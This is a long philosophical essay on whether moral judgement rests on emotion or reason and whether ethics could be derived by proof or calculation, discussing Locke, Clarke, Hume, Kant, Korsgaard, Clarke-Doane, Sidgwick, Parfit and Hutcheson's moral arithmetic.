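# Emotion in moral judgement and whether ethics can be purely mathematical

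## What emotion, moral judgement and mathematical ethics mean

Philosophers have long disagreed about whether people tell right from wrong by feeling or by reasoning. Sentimentalism covers views that treat emotions, or lasting dispositions to feel them, as fundamental to moral thought, moral facts or moral knowledge. Moral rationalism is the view that reason alone can establish what is right and wrong. Some rationalists have hoped for a stricter ethics in which one could prove moral verdicts like theorems or calculate them.

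The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Sentimentalism* (2014) introduces the dispute with a story from the primatologist Frans de Waal's *The Age of Empathy* (2009). J. is a handyman in a small seaside town in France. A neighbour he barely knew kept asking him how to put a skylight in a roof, so J. went over and worked from morning to late evening, more or less alone, because the neighbour could hardly hold a hammer. At midday the neighbour's wife cooked lunch and ate it with her husband, and they offered J. nothing. The labour would normally have cost over 600 euros, but J. asked for no money. A few days later the neighbour mentioned a scuba diving course that cost about 150 euros and said how much fun it would be to do together. J. saw a chance for the man to return the favour and replied that he would love to come but couldn't afford it, and the neighbour went alone.

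Most readers feel something against the neighbour and think he acted wrongly. They reach this judgement easily, even though he broke no agreement, since J. never asked for one. Sentimentalists think the feeling is in some way more fundamental than the judgement.

A moral judgement is a person's verdict that something is, for example, right, wrong, fair or cruel. As a rule of thumb for separating such verdicts from plain dislike, Avramova and Inbar (2013), in *Emotion and moral judgment*, suggest that a moral judgement nearly always comes with a belief that somebody deserves reward or punishment, even if only praise or gossip. A person who simply prefers not to smoke has no view about what smokers deserve. Moral judgements include verdicts that an act is wrong, a person blameworthy or a character mean, and Kauppinen (2022), in *What Roles Do Emotions Play in Morality?*, suggests that emotion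 may have more to do with some of these than with others.

An emotion is an episode, such as anger or guilt, that combines an appraisal of a situation, a feeling and a tendency to act. Anger at the neighbour involves seeing him as having taken advantage of J., feeling heated and having an urge to tell him so. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science adds bodily changes and facial expressions to these usual components, and distinguishes the episode from the disposition behind it. For example, a woman who fears dogs may not be feeling afraid at the moment. A sentiment is a lasting disposition to feel certain emotions towards a kind of thing.

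Theorists disagree about which of these components makes an episode an emotion, and the answer affects how emotion relates to moral judgement. On one theory, being angry at a man is the same thing as judging that he has done you or someone else wrong. If so, the reader's two responses to the neighbour are one, and there is little left to argue about. The standard objection is that emotions can survive the opposite judgement, as when people go on fearing things they judge to be harmless. William James identified emotions with felt changes in the body, and it is much harder to see how a racing heart could be part of the thought that the neighbour acted wrongly.

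### How the feeling and the verdict might be related

Emotion might cause the verdict, as when anger leads the reader to conclude that the neighbour did wrong. The psychologist Jonathan Haidt holds that most moral judgements come from quick flashes of feeling, and that people reason afterwards to defend them. Causal claims vary in strength, and Avramova and Inbar distinguish emotion that amplifies a judgement from emotion that moralises, which would make people see a morally neutral act as wrong. Amplifying anger makes people harsher on tax cheats, who already break a moral rule, but doesn't change their opinion of poor dancers. In 2013, Avramova and Inbar found very limited evidence that emotion moralises.

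The judgement might also come before the emotion. The reader registers that the neighbour took a day's work and gave nothing back, judges that to be wrong, and gets angry as a result. Huebner, Dwyer and Hauser (2009), in *The role of emotion in moral psychology*, favour this order, on which moral judgements come from how people understand causes and intentions, and emotion often follows and motivates action. A fast verdict doesn't show that emotion came first, because reasoning can be fast and unconscious too. May and Kumar give the example of someone who resolves to avoid a Mr Williams and, ten days later, jumps behind a wall on seeing him in a lobby. That takes an inference, even if the person never notices making it.

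People who say that emotion distorts moral judgement accept that emotion is a cause of it, but think it makes the judgement worse. An envious person, for example, readily finds flaws in whoever they envy. Immanuel Kant regarded emotions as distortions of this kind, or at best as after-effects of a judgement that reason had already made. But calling a judgement distorted requires some idea of what the undistorted judgement would have been, and sentimentalists can supply one too. Adam Smith, for example, appealed to what an informed and impartial spectator would feel. So the fact that emotion can distort moral judgement, which everyone accepts, is not much of an argument for rationalism.

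The remaining possibility is the constitutive claim: emotion is part of what a moral judgement or concept is, and not merely its cause, effect or distortion. In its most direct form, the claim is that the anger is an ingredient of the verdict. Take away the anger and every disposition to feel it, and what remains may be an accurate description of an unpaid day's work, but it is no longer the thought that the neighbour acted wrongly. (Psychologists sometimes use the word differently. Strohminger (2017), in *Four Unwarranted Assumptions about the Role of Emotion in Moral Judgment*, applies "constitutive" to the hypothesis that emotion can give moral weight to innocent acts, which is a strong claim about causes.)

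Several of these relations could hold at once. Anger may prompt a verdict, and the verdict may later stir up the anger again. This makes the evidence hard to interpret. Brain areas associated with emotion are active when people make moral judgements, but Kauppinen (2012) points out in *Sentimentalism* that one would expect this whether emotion causes the judgement, results from it or constitutes it. Even showing that emotion influences moral judgement may not show that moral judgement requires it. Strohminger compares this to a mathematics exam. If sadness lowered people's marks, nobody would conclude that mathematics requires emotion.

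### The sentimentalist theses

Sentimentalists don't all make the same claim. The Stanford Encyclopedia separates four, each of which answers a different question about the neighbour.

- Why do people think he did wrong? Explanatory sentimentalists answer that emotions or sentiments are what fundamentally explain such thoughts.
- What does thinking it consist in? Judgement sentimentalists answer that it consists at least partly in an emotion or similar attitude, or else is a belief about emotions.
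- What makes the thought true, if it is true? For metaphysical sentimentalists, moral facts depend on what causes or merits certain emotional responses.
- How does anyone know? Epistemic sentimentalists give emotions a central role in justifying or understanding moral verdicts.

The thesis about judgement is the constitutive claim again, and it can be read in two ways. On the first reading, the judgement consists partly in anger, so the judge has to be angry or at least disposed to be. On the second, the judgement is a belief that resentment towards the neighbour would be fitting, meaning that his conduct merits it. Emotion is then part of what the judge is thinking about, and the judge can be calm. Philosophers have developed both versions at length.

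A thoroughgoing sentimentalist accepts all four theses, but it is possible to accept only some of them. Shaun Nichols, for instance, thinks that people treat a rule as moral, rather than as a local convention, when it forbids something that upsets them independently of the rule. That is an explanatory thesis. On his view, a particular judgement need not contain an emotion, because a person can apply the rule without feeling anything once it is in place. His reader might condemn the neighbour without emotion, even though the rule would never have had its moral status if what it forbids didn't upset people.

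Error theorists hold that nothing is really right or wrong, because people who make moral claims attribute to the world features it doesn't have. An error theorist could accept that anger explains the verdict on the neighbour and still deny that there is any moral fact for the anger to create or reveal.

Whether moral facts depend on emotion is also a separate question from whether moral knowledge does. Perhaps an act is wrong if any informed, impartial spectator would disapprove of it. Moral facts would then depend on sentiment, but someone could try to work out the spectator's reaction from evidence without sharing it, as a lawyer predicts a jury's verdict. Conversely, someone who thinks wrongness exists independently of human feelings can hold that people detect it through anger.

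An objection to one of these theses may therefore not apply to the others. If calm people can make genuine moral judgements, that counts against the view that every moral judgement contains a felt emotion, but not against Nichols's view. Rationalists can accept that emotions influence moral judgement, and they have traditionally insisted on this influence while deploring it.

### What "mathematical ethics" can mean

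A purely mathematical account of ethics would derive moral verdicts by proof or calculation, with no appeal to feeling at any step. People have used the term "mathematical ethics" for at least three different projects.

John Locke thought moral claims could be proved from definitions. His example, which Philosophy Pages' *A Guide to Locke's Essay* quotes, is "Where there is no Property, there is no Injustice", a proposition he thought as certain as anything in Euclid. Property, for Locke, is a right to something, and injustice is the violation of such a right, so where nobody has a right there is nothing to violate. He thought this could work for morals in general because moral ideas, like mathematical ones, are not copies of things in the world and so cannot misrepresent them, which lets us trace the relations between these ideas with certainty. David Hume later attacked the idea of moral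 proof, but the handyman case raises a separate problem for Locke's definition. J. gave his labour away freely, so it is not obvious that the neighbour violated any right of his, and if he didn't, then by definition there was no injustice. Either readers who find the neighbour unjust are mistaken or the definition has left something out, and they can't use the proof to decide which.

A second project replaces proof with a formula that turns described facts into verdicts. In classical utilitarianism, the best-known case, an act *a* is right if and only if *U(a)* ≥ *U(b)* for every alternative *b* open to the agent, where *U(a)* is the total pleasure minus the total pain that would follow from *a*. *Standards of Evaluation*, a set of course notes from Texas A&M University-Corpus Christi, applies this kind of rule to a man with a painful terminal cancer who asks whether suicide would be permissible.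 Given certain assumptions about his pain and the effects on those around him, the utilitarian rule returns "yes". Divine command theory, on which an act is wrong if God forbids it, returns "no" because of the commandment against killing. Both arguments can be put in logically valid form, so calculation can show what follows from each formula but not which formula to choose.

The formula also changes what matters about the neighbour. To decide whether he should have paid for J.'s diving course, a utilitarian asks what the 150 euros would have done for each of them. The unpaid day on the roof is in the past, so it counts only if it affects what happens next, for example by making J. less willing to help other people.

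A machine could compute moral verdicts by applying the utilitarian formula, or by learning to imitate the verdicts of thousands of people, with no theory of ethics that a philosopher would recognise. The imitating machine would work entirely by calculation, but it might not amount to a purely mathematical account of ethics, because those people's feelings might have shaped every example it learned from.

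In *Mathematics, Morality & Machines* (2010), Byers and Schleifer argued that no machine could make real moral judgements, because algorithms work only in domains free of conflict and ambiguity. They also predicted that computers would never match human competence in language. Computers now handle language fluently even though it is thoroughly ambiguous, so the general principle looks wrong. Their smaller point about moral deduction has held up better. If all cruelty is wrong and an act is cruel, it follows trivially that the act is wrong. The hard part is deciding whether the act is cruel, and the deduction doesn't help with that.

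A moral formula is different from a machine that applies it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Theory* (2022) distinguishes a criterion of rightness, which determines which acts are right, from a decision procedure, which is a method for choosing what to do. Jeremy Bentham, an early utilitarian, did not want people to apply the principle of utility on every occasion, mainly because of the burden of doing so. A formula might be the correct criterion even if no person or computer could ever gather the facts needed to apply it.

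Rationalism doesn't depend on the success of moral theorems or moral arithmetic. Kantians believe in a kind of practical reasoning that is neither logical demonstration nor the prediction of consequences. Kauppinen notes that sentimentalist arguments have been accused of simply assuming that no such reasoning exists.

### What it takes to be coherent

The question of whether an ethics without emotion would be coherent may mean several things. The philosopher Richard Brandt, quoted in the Texas A&M notes, wanted a moral theory to be internally consistent, precise enough for people to determine what it implies for action, and, most importantly, to have implications that thoughtful people of wide experience could accept. Three tests similar to his standards are consistency, determinacy and recognisability.

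An account is consistent if it doesn't contradict itself. According to the notes, a popular form of cultural relativism fails this test because it claims both that right and wrong are always relative to a culture and that it is wrong, for everyone everywhere, to judge another culture's practices.

An account is determinate if it gives definite answers. Consistency doesn't guarantee this, since a set of axioms can be free of contradiction and still imply nothing about J. and his neighbour. Critics of virtue ethics make this kind of objection when they say that "do what a virtuous person would do" leaves people unsure what their obligations are.

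An account is recognisable if it describes morality and not some other system of rules. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Moral Development*, most definitions of morality include concern with how people ought to treat each other, including welfare, rights, justice and fairness. An account can be consistent and determinate without being about morality. For example, the rule that an act is right if and only if it lasts an even number of minutes, rounded to the nearest minute, is consistent and decides every case in which someone can time the act. But it is not recognisable as a moral view about how the neighbour should have treated J, because it ignores all of those concerns.

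Recognisability is a weaker requirement than Brandt's. Kant held that one should never lie, even to a would-be murderer looking for his victim. Hardly anyone accepts that verdict, but it is plainly a moral one. Brandt's stronger requirement also raises a difficulty for anyone who wants to keep emotion out of ethics altogether, because the reactions of thoughtful people may depend partly on emotion. If they do, a theory tested against those reactions also relies on emotion, however rigorous its mathematics. A rationalist can reply that such reactions are products of reason, but that requires an argument about their origins that the mathematics doesn't provide.

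When sentimentalists call a purely mathematical ethics incoherent, they usually mean that it would not be recognisable as morality. To support this, they have to show that no account could capture what morality is about while leaving emotion out. The even-minutes rule doesn't show this, because it ignores welfare and fairness as well as feeling. Utilitarianism is the harder case for them because its formula is almost entirely about welfare but doesn't mention guilt or resentment.

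## Whether right and wrong can be proved like theorems

Locke's proof that there is no injustice without property relies only on his definitions of the two words. Property is a right to something and injustice is the violation of such a right, so there can be no injustice where nobody has a right to anything. Locke's second example in *An Essay Concerning Humane Understanding* (1690) is that no government allows absolute liberty. Government involves rules that people have to follow, and absolute liberty means doing whatever one pleases, so nobody can have both.

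These arguments are valid, but they don't settle any moral question that people disagree about. A landowner who thinks that squatters wrong him can accept the proof about property, and so can a radical who thinks that nobody can own land. They disagree about whether there is a right to land, which the proof doesn't address. Hume complained in 1748 that Locke's proposition was "nothing but a more imperfect definition". The word "right" is already a moral word, so any moral content in the conclusion comes from the definitions.

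Geometry relies on more than definitions, as Locke's own comparison shows. He wrote that he was as certain of his proposition as he was that the angles of a triangle equal two right angles. But that theorem doesn't follow from the definition of a triangle as a figure with three straight sides. The proof also needs Euclid's postulate about parallel lines. In hyperbolic geometry, which rejects that postulate, the angles of a triangle add up to less than 180 degrees. An ethics that resembled geometry would therefore need moral postulates as well as definitions.

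Locke hoped to derive our duties from the idea of God as our infinitely powerful, good and wise maker, and of ourselves as rational creatures who depend on him. Duncan explains in *Morality and Relations before Hume* that Locke took an action to be morally good if it conforms to a law, and thought the true standard was God's law. This gives the system some content, but someone can understand all the words and still doubt that we ought to obey whoever made us.

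Locke blamed the slow progress of moral science on practical obstacles. A geometer can draw a diagram and check it, whereas a moralist has only words, and people use the same word for different ideas. Moral ideas are also complicated, so people leave parts of them out without noticing, like someone who tries to prove something about a heptagon but draws it with an angle missing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Locke's Moral Philosophy* reports that his friend William Molyneux pressed him in 1693 to write the treatise on morality he had promised, and that Catharine Trotter Cockburn, who defended his philosophy in print, did the same in 1702. Locke never wrote it. Clearer words would have helped with the obstacles he listed, but they would not have supplied the missing postulates.

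### Wrongdoing as a kind of contradiction

Samuel Clarke, an English philosopher and clergyman, made a stronger claim in lectures he published in 1706. He held that things have eternal and necessary relations to each other, which make some conduct fit and other conduct unfit, and that every rational being is obliged to do what is fit. For example, he thought it fit that we worship God because God is infinitely superior to us. He thought anyone who considers such cases sees the fitness as plainly as they see that one number is larger than another. He considered it as absurd to do wrong knowingly as to deny that the whole is bigger than its part, because the wrongdoer acts as if things were not what they are.

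Clarke's most persuasive case is equity. If I judge it reasonable for you to do something for me, then by the same judgement it is reasonable for me to do it for you in the same circumstances. Clarke compared someone who denies this to a man who grants that two and three equal five but denies that five equals two and three. Equality is symmetric, so if *a* = *b*, then *b* = *a*, and Clarke thought that moral judgements must likewise still hold when the two people swap places.

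Clarke's principle does rule out double standards. Suppose the neighbour from the skylight story had once spent a day on someone else's roof and thought the owner owed him something for it. If he now thinks he owes J. nothing, he has to point to a relevant difference between the two days or give up one of the judgements. But if he thinks nobody ever owes anything for a favour, and shrugs when others take advantage of him, he can freeload without violating the principle.

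Calling the act itself a contradiction is also a mistake. Contradictions hold between claims, and a thief who admits that stealing is wrong but steals anyway needn't believe two incompatible things. Clarke partly recognized this, since he granted that people can't help assenting to a plain truth but can refuse to act on it. Henry Sidgwick, though largely sympathetic to Clarke's rationalism, found it patently absurd to say that a man who wilfully acts unjustly wills things to be what they cannot be.

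The step from relation to fitness is no easier. Duncan points out that "God created us" doesn't by itself yield "it is fit that we worship God". One seems to need a further premise, that it is fit to worship creators, and a similar premise for every other relation Clarke mentions. The philosopher J. L. Mackie, whom Duncan quotes, agreed that we *seem* to see moral requirements arising directly from the facts of a situation, but thought that this fell far short of a demonstration. One of Clarke's two arguments for the duty of benevolence also fits poorly with a mathematical ethics, because it starts from people's natural affection for their children and friends.

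William Wollaston tried to show that a wrong action implies something that contradicts the truth. As Mattey describes the view in *Notes on Hume's Treatise*, a man who acts as if he had a fortune when he has none is living a lie, and his act is wrong because it conflicts with the truth. Similarly, a thief treats the goods as his own when they aren't. Hume replied that if the wrong lay in giving people false beliefs, an adulterer could make himself innocent by closing the shutters. His more serious objection was that the thief's "lie" is about property, and we can't understand property without already having some idea of right and wrong.

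### Hume's four relations and the oak

Hume published his general argument against demonstrable ethics in 1740, in the third book of *A Treatise of Human Nature*. In *Moral Distinctions not deriv'd from Reason*, he also argues that reason alone can't move anyone to act, but the general argument, which concerns relations, doesn't depend on that claim.

1. The understanding does two things: it compares ideas, and it infers matters of fact.
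2. Everyone agrees that we can't demonstrate matters of fact. So if vice and virtue are demonstrable, they must consist in relations.
3. Only four relations admit of demonstration: resemblance, contrariety, degrees in quality, and proportions in quantity and number.
4. All four hold between lifeless things. One stone can resemble another, be darker than it or weigh twice as much.
5. So if wrongness consisted in these relations, stones could do wrong. They can't, and so it doesn't.

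Hume doesn't prove the third step. He challenges his opponents to name a fifth relation and says he can't refute a system that nobody has explained. Modern logic makes his list look too short, because logicians can prove theorems about any relation (such as "ancestor of" or "between") once someone supplies axioms for it. But this is limited help to the rationalist, since it means only that there could be a demonstrative science of moral relations if we had the axioms.

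Hume illustrates the point with an oak that drops an acorn, which grows into a sapling that eventually overtops and kills the parent tree. The oak caused the sapling to exist and the sapling caused the oak's destruction, just as when a child murders his father. Hume asks which relation in the parricide is missing from the trees. If there is none, and nobody blames the sapling, then we don't discover that parricide is wrong by discovering relations.

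Hume anticipated the obvious objection that the sapling didn't mean to do it. He replied that the murderer's will is only the cause of the killing, as the laws of matter and motion are in the sapling's case, and that the relations are the same even though their causes differ.

I don't think many people now would find this satisfactory, and they have good reason not to. An intention causes things, but it is also about something. The son means his father to die and knows who he is, whereas the sapling has no attitude to the oak. "Intends the death of" looks like a good relation, and it holds only between a creature with a mind and something else. Hume had demanded roughly this sort of relation, one that holds between "internal actions" and external objects but never between two external objects, and he thought it difficult to imagine one. Intention is at least a strong candidate, and it would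 explain why we judge a son who kills his father by accident so differently from one who means to.

Hume has another argument, though. People condemn incest in humans but not in animals, even though animals have "sense, and appetite, and will". Someone might answer that animals lack the reason to see that it is wrong. Hume replies that this is circular, because the wrongness must already be there before reason can see it. A rationalist can respond that reason does more than detect wrongness. Perhaps only creatures who can consider reasons are subject to moral requirements.

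Hume's other fallback is harder to answer. He asks us to examine a wilful murder and look for the fact that we call vice. This time he includes the murderer's passions, motives, volitions and thoughts among the things we will find, so the intention is already in the description. We still don't find the vice until we look within ourselves and find a feeling of disapproval. The defender of intention has found a relation that separates the son from the sapling, but hasn't yet *proved* that standing in it is wrong. That proof needs a premise such as "it is wrong to kill intentionally without justification", which is a moral claim. Hume makes the same demand in his famous remark about "is" and "ought". When writers move from claims about what is to claims about what ought to be, he wants them to explain how the new relation follows from the others.

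Hume concludes that morality is "more properly felt than judg'd of". He argues by elimination, so his argument is only as strong as his list of what reason can do. A version of his own objection to rationalism also applies to his view, since wine and music please us but we don't call them virtuous. He answers that moral pleasure is a peculiar kind of pleasure, which we feel when we consider a character without reference to our own interest. A rationalist could equally say that moral relations are a peculiar kind of relation. Both would then need to explain what makes the kind peculiar.

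### Kant and the lying promise

Immanuel Kant located morality in the will, which trees lack, so the example of trees does not count against his view. In the *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785), he tells people to act only on a maxim that they can at the same time will to become a universal law. A maxim is the principle someone acts on, which typically covers what they will do, in what circumstances and for what purpose.

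One of Kant's examples is a man who needs money. He knows that he won't be able to repay a loan, and that nobody will lend to him unless he promises to. His maxim is roughly that when he needs money, he will borrow it and promise to pay it back, although he knows he never will. If everyone in need did this, as if by a law of nature, nobody would believe such promises, and a promise would no longer get anyone a loan. So the man can't coherently will both to carry out his plan and for everyone else to do the same, because his plan works only as long as other people mostly keep their promises.

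John Stuart Mill suspected that Kant's objection came down to the unhappiness of a world without credit, though Kant didn't mean it that way. Mill thought Kant had failed to find any contradiction in everyone's adopting outrageously immoral rules, and had shown only that nobody would choose the consequences.

G. W. F. Hegel's 1821 version of the complaint was that Kant's test is empty. There is no contradiction in a world without property. Theft contradicts something only if we have already decided that property should exist and that people should respect it. The same seems to go for promises, since a world in which nobody can make one is bleak but not impossible. If Hegel is right, Kant has the same problem as Locke, and the moral content comes from whatever institutions we assume at the start.

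Kantians have a good reply to this. Christine Korsgaard argued in 1985 that the contradiction is best understood as a practical one, between the universal practice and the man's own purpose. He wants to get money by making a promise, but if everyone did as he does, that method would stop working. So he can't approve of everyone using it without giving up on it himself. This argument doesn't assume that promising is valuable, and it shows something objectionable about him, which is that he makes an exception of himself.

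The test isn't empty, but it can give the wrong verdict. Someone who swims at six in the morning because the pool is empty then has a plan that would fail if everyone did the same, yet he has done nothing wrong. A man who kills a rival out of hatred may still be able to carry out his plan in a world where everyone takes revenge. Korsgaard acknowledged that acts like killing, which don't depend on any convention, are harder for her interpretation to handle. The verdict also depends on how one describes the maxim. "I will make a lying promise to a lender named Anselm on the 29th of February" could be a universal law without much damage to trust. The Kantian answer is that this isn't the man's real maxim, since he would lie just as readily to Bertha in March. That seems right to me as far as it goes, but it means that anyone applying the test, even with a program, must first judge which features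 of the situation matter to the man.

The test also needs facts about people. Suppose the neighbour's maxim was to accept free help and give nothing back. If everyone did that, people like J. might stop climbing onto roofs, depending on how much they mind ingratitude, which is a fact about their sentiments that logic can't supply.

Kant also thought that we can conceive of a world in which nobody helps anyone, but can't *will* it, because each of us may need help. And he tells us never to treat humanity merely as a means. This explains much better what is wrong with the lying promise, since the lender can't agree to a scheme that works by deceiving him. But the claim that people have a worth that rules out treating them merely as means is substantive. Kant argues for it at length, and a person who rejects it hasn't contradicted himself the way someone who denies Locke's proposition has.

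Feeling does have a place in Kant's system. He held that recognising the moral law humbles our self-conceit and so produces a feeling of respect, which he distinguished from other feelings because reason itself produces it. Respect motivates us to follow the law despite contrary inclinations, but it doesn't determine which maxims are permissible. In 1797 he wrote that a human being with no moral feeling at all would be morally dead. Kant therefore thought that duties could be derived without consulting emotion, but that people who could feel nothing in response to the moral law would not be moral agents in any ordinary sense.

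### Why consistency does not select a morality

Requiring only that a morality not contradict itself rules out very little. If a moral code labels each of ten kinds of act either "right" or "wrong", there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible codes. None contradicts itself, because each kind of act gets only one label. One code presumably matches your own beliefs about those acts, and another is the opposite on every one.

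A vile moral code can be both systematic and coherent. Under one such code, pain matters only when members of a ruling caste feel it, and an act is right if and only if no available alternative would leave that caste in less pain. This code is consistent, and we can use it to judge any act once we know the facts. It is also recognisable as a moral view, though a horrible one, since it is about whose welfare counts. Clarke's equity doesn't exclude it either, if its defenders would accept the same treatment had they been born outside the caste. R. M. Hare, who built his moral theory on the requirement that people universalise their judgements, admitted in *Freedom and Reason* (1963) that a Nazi could meet this requirement if he sincerely wanted to die in the event that he turned out to be Jewish. Hare expected such fanatics to be rare, but that is a psychological claim rather than a logical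 one.

Consistency still has some use in moral argument. If I believe that all cruelty is wrong, that bullfighting is cruel and that bullfighting is fine, I have to give up one of these beliefs. But dropping any one of the three would restore consistency, and logic doesn't determine which one I should drop.

Geometry is in the same position. Suppose two straight lines cross a third, and the interior angles on one side add up to less than 180 degrees. In Euclidean geometry the two lines must meet if extended far enough, but in hyperbolic geometry they need not. Clarke-Doane, in *Objectivity and Evaluation*, notes that each of these geometries is consistent if the other is. Whether such lines must meet in physical space has an answer that we could investigate, but in pure mathematics the only thing left to settle is which geometry's lines we mean.

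So a rationalist can fairly ask why anyone should hold ethics to a higher standard than mathematics. Justin Clarke-Doane's *Morality and Mathematics* (2020) compares the two in detail. Its main conclusions, summarised in his *Précis of Morality and Mathematics* (2024), are awkward for both sides. He argues that mathematics is no more provable or self-evident than morality. Mathematicians prove theorems from axioms, but their disputes about axioms, such as the axiom of choice in set theory, come down to conflicting intuitions. He also thinks that mathematical beliefs have no better claim to empirical support than moral ones. On his view, anyone who rejects moral facts because we couldn't know about them should reject mathematical facts too.

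But he thinks the two subjects differ in another way. Mathematicians can resolve a dispute over rival axioms by treating them as true of different structures, but the same approach doesn't settle what to do in ethics. Suppose that we ought to kill one person to save five, and define a rival notion, ought*, on which we ought* not to. Both notions are well defined, and each verdict is true in its own terms. We still have to decide whether to kill the one, and knowing that there are two concepts doesn't help, since we can't follow both verdicts. Clarke-Doane concludes that no fact settles what to do, not even a fact about what we ought to do. He calls this the New Open Question Argument, after G. E. Moore's argument that someone can know all the descriptive facts about a thing and still intelligibly ask whether it is good.

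If Clarke-Doane is right, even a perfect moral proof would not settle what to do. Someone could follow every line, accept that they ought to keep the promise, and still wonder whether to go by *ought* or by *ought\**. It doesn't follow that emotion settles the matter. Clarke-Doane describes settling what to do as an act, an expression of agency, and people can make decisions with little emotion.

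Clarke-Doane (2024) responds to three of his critics in *Replies to Carroll, Horwich and McGrath*. Paul Horwich thinks mathematics is better justified than ethics because our best scientific explanations use it. Clarke-Doane answers that this requires a clear line between mathematical and physical things, which he can't find in modern physics. The physicist Sean Carroll treats mathematics with no physical application as a set of conditionals of the form "if you accept these axioms, you can prove this theorem". Clarke-Doane objects that facts about whether a theory is consistent, including Carroll's own physics, would then also be only conditional. For related reasons, Clarke-Doane makes an exception for arithmetic in his own pluralism. Carroll's view seems more attractive to me as a description of moral proofs than of mathematics, because "if you accept the caste axiom, you may ignore this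 man's pain" is true even though nobody should act on it.

Sarah McGrath's objections bear most directly on ethics. She doubts that every moral notion has rivals like ought*, and suggests there may be just one relevant property, as some philosophers think there is just one property of being conscious. Clarke-Doane replies that we could still ask whether to be guided by it. He argues that if a child is drowning and you can help, you don't also need to check that helping would be good, and that even if (impossibly) it weren't, you should still help. The example is effective, but I'm not sure it supports his point. A realist will say that the drowning is *what makes* helping good, and that we can't keep the drowning while supposing that helping isn't good. McGrath also suggests that moral theories might explain why the things to do are the things to do, without having to settle anyone's deliberation.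 Clarke-Doane fears that this would make ethics no more practical than sociology. Eklund, who raised a similar challenge in *Choosing Normative Concepts*, thinks the idea of many equally good normative concepts has serious problems that Clarke-Doane passes over too quickly.

### Self-evident axioms

I think the rationalist's best answer is to stop trying to prove everything. Mathematics starts from axioms that people accept because they can see, on reflection, that they are true. Perhaps ethics does too, and the caste code is consistent but has a false axiom.

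Sidgwick made a careful attempt to state the moral axioms in *The Methods of Ethics* (1874). One is a cautious version of Clarke's equity: it can't be right for A to treat B in a way in which it would be wrong for B to treat A, merely because they are two different people. Another is that a smaller good now is not preferable to a greater good later just because it comes sooner. A third is that, from the point of view of the universe, one person's good is no more important than anyone else's. He also required an axiom to have clear terms, to still seem evident after careful reflection, to be consistent with other axioms, and to be undisputed among competent judges.

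The axiom about A and B easily meets these conditions, but, as we saw with Clarke, it forbids arbitrary distinctions without settling which distinctions are arbitrary. The axiom about everyone's good is much stronger and excludes the caste code outright. But an egoist can grant that his good is no more important than anyone else's from the point of view of the universe and still ask why he should take up that point of view. Sidgwick took this objection seriously and concluded that it is also reasonable for a person to aim at his own greatest happiness. This aim can conflict with the general good, and he ended the book with no way to reconcile the two unless there is a God who rewards self-sacrifice. By his own standards, the method of self-evidence hadn't produced a single consistent system.

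Derek Parfit's examples make the approach more persuasive. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), he imagined a man who cares about his future pleasures and pains in the ordinary way, except that he does not care what happens to him on any future Tuesday. He would choose agony on Tuesday over mild pain on Wednesday. He knows that the agony will be just as bad as on any other day and that he will be the one who feels it. His preferences are consistent and rest on no factual mistake, yet most people find it obvious that he has a reason to choose the mild pain. In *On What Matters* (2011), Parfit argued that we can know such claims are true by thinking about them, and compared them to the truths of logic and mathematics.

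Sharon Street, who thinks that reasons depend on what people value, replied in 2009 that the man looks irrational mainly because we fail to imagine him properly. If we pictured someone whose whole psychology worked this way, she argued, we would see him as deeply strange but not mistaken. It's hard to know how to settle this. Parfit's verdict seems right to me, but it would seem right to anyone with ordinary human concern for their own future, whether or not it was true.

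This is a form of what Berry, in *Morality and Mathematics Book Review*, calls an access worry. If there are facts of this kind, our getting them right can look like a mysterious coincidence. Mathematics faces the same worry, and mathematicians have been wrong before about what seemed self-evident. Clarke's favourite certainty, that the whole is greater than its part, fails for infinite collections on the standard way of comparing their sizes, because one can pair off all the whole numbers with just the even ones. Gottlob Frege based arithmetic on a principle about collections that he took to be a law of logic, until Bertrand Russell derived a contradiction from it in 1902. The caste axiom will never produce a contradiction like the one that showed mathematicians something was wrong.

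Sidgwick warned of the most important danger here, which is that a strong sentiment can be mistaken for an intuition, and that it takes careful reflection to tell them apart. A sentimentalist will wonder whether anything would remain if we removed every sentiment. In Parfit's case, we probably couldn't see what is wrong with choosing agony unless we knew what pain is like. But that is knowledge of a sensation, and a creature could have it and want to spare everyone pain without ever having felt guilt or resentment.

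## Calculating the best outcome, and where the numbers come from

A creature that wanted to spare everyone pain would still have to choose between acts that hurt different people by different amounts. It could put numbers on the pains and add them up. One of the first philosophers to try this, Francis Hutcheson, was a sentimentalist. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Francis Hutcheson*, he thought a moral sense makes us take pleasure in kind actions and love the people who do them, even when we gain nothing ourselves. Yet the 1725 title page of his main work on the subject included the words "an Attempt to introduce a Mathematical Calculation in Subjects of Morality".

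### Hutcheson's arithmetic of virtue

The central formula in Hutcheson's *Inquiry into the Original of Beauty and Virtue* is

*M* = *B* × *A*

Here *M* is the "moment of good" (the quantity of public good a person produces), *B* is the person's benevolence and *A* is their ability. Dividing by ability gives *B* = *M*/*A*. Hutcheson equated virtue with benevolence, so this ratio is his measure of how virtuous someone is.

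Suppose a general could do at most 10 units of good, and a shopkeeper 2. The general does 6 and the shopkeeper 1.5. The general's virtue is 6/10 = 0.6 and the shopkeeper's is 1.5/2 = 0.75, so the shopkeeper is the better person despite doing a quarter as much good. Hutcheson also corrected for self-interest. If hope of a reward accounts for 1 of the general's units, we subtract it and get (6 − 1)/10 = 0.5. If the shopkeeper gave up an advantage worth 0.3, we add it and get (1.5 + 0.3)/2 = 0.9. Hutcheson was delighted that, on this measure, neither poverty nor misfortune can keep anyone from "the most heroick Virtue".

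He also used the formula as evidence for the moral sense. If we approved of people only for the benefits they bring, we would look at *M* and ignore *A*. But we think better of a person's small kindness when we learn that it was all they could manage, whereas we don't like a barren farm any better on learning that it yields as much as it can.

Francis Hutcheson had a separate rule for choosing between actions, which was that the best action "procures the greatest Happiness for the greatest Numbers". In the passage, which Liberty Fund reprints, he wrote that our moral sense leads us to judge this way. The arithmetic therefore described what the moral sense approves, and he never meant it to replace that sense.

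To measure evil, Hutcheson replaced benevolence with hatred and again subtracted self-interest. Jonathan Bennett, in his notes to a modernised text of Hutcheson's *The origin of our ideas of virtue or moral good*, imagines someone pleading that a murder wasn't quite so vile because the killer, besides hating the victim, stood to inherit her wealth. Bennett suspects that Hutcheson copied the structure from benevolence without thinking about it. The formula might still be a fair measure of how much the killer hated her, but it fails as a measure of wickedness because greed is a vice too.

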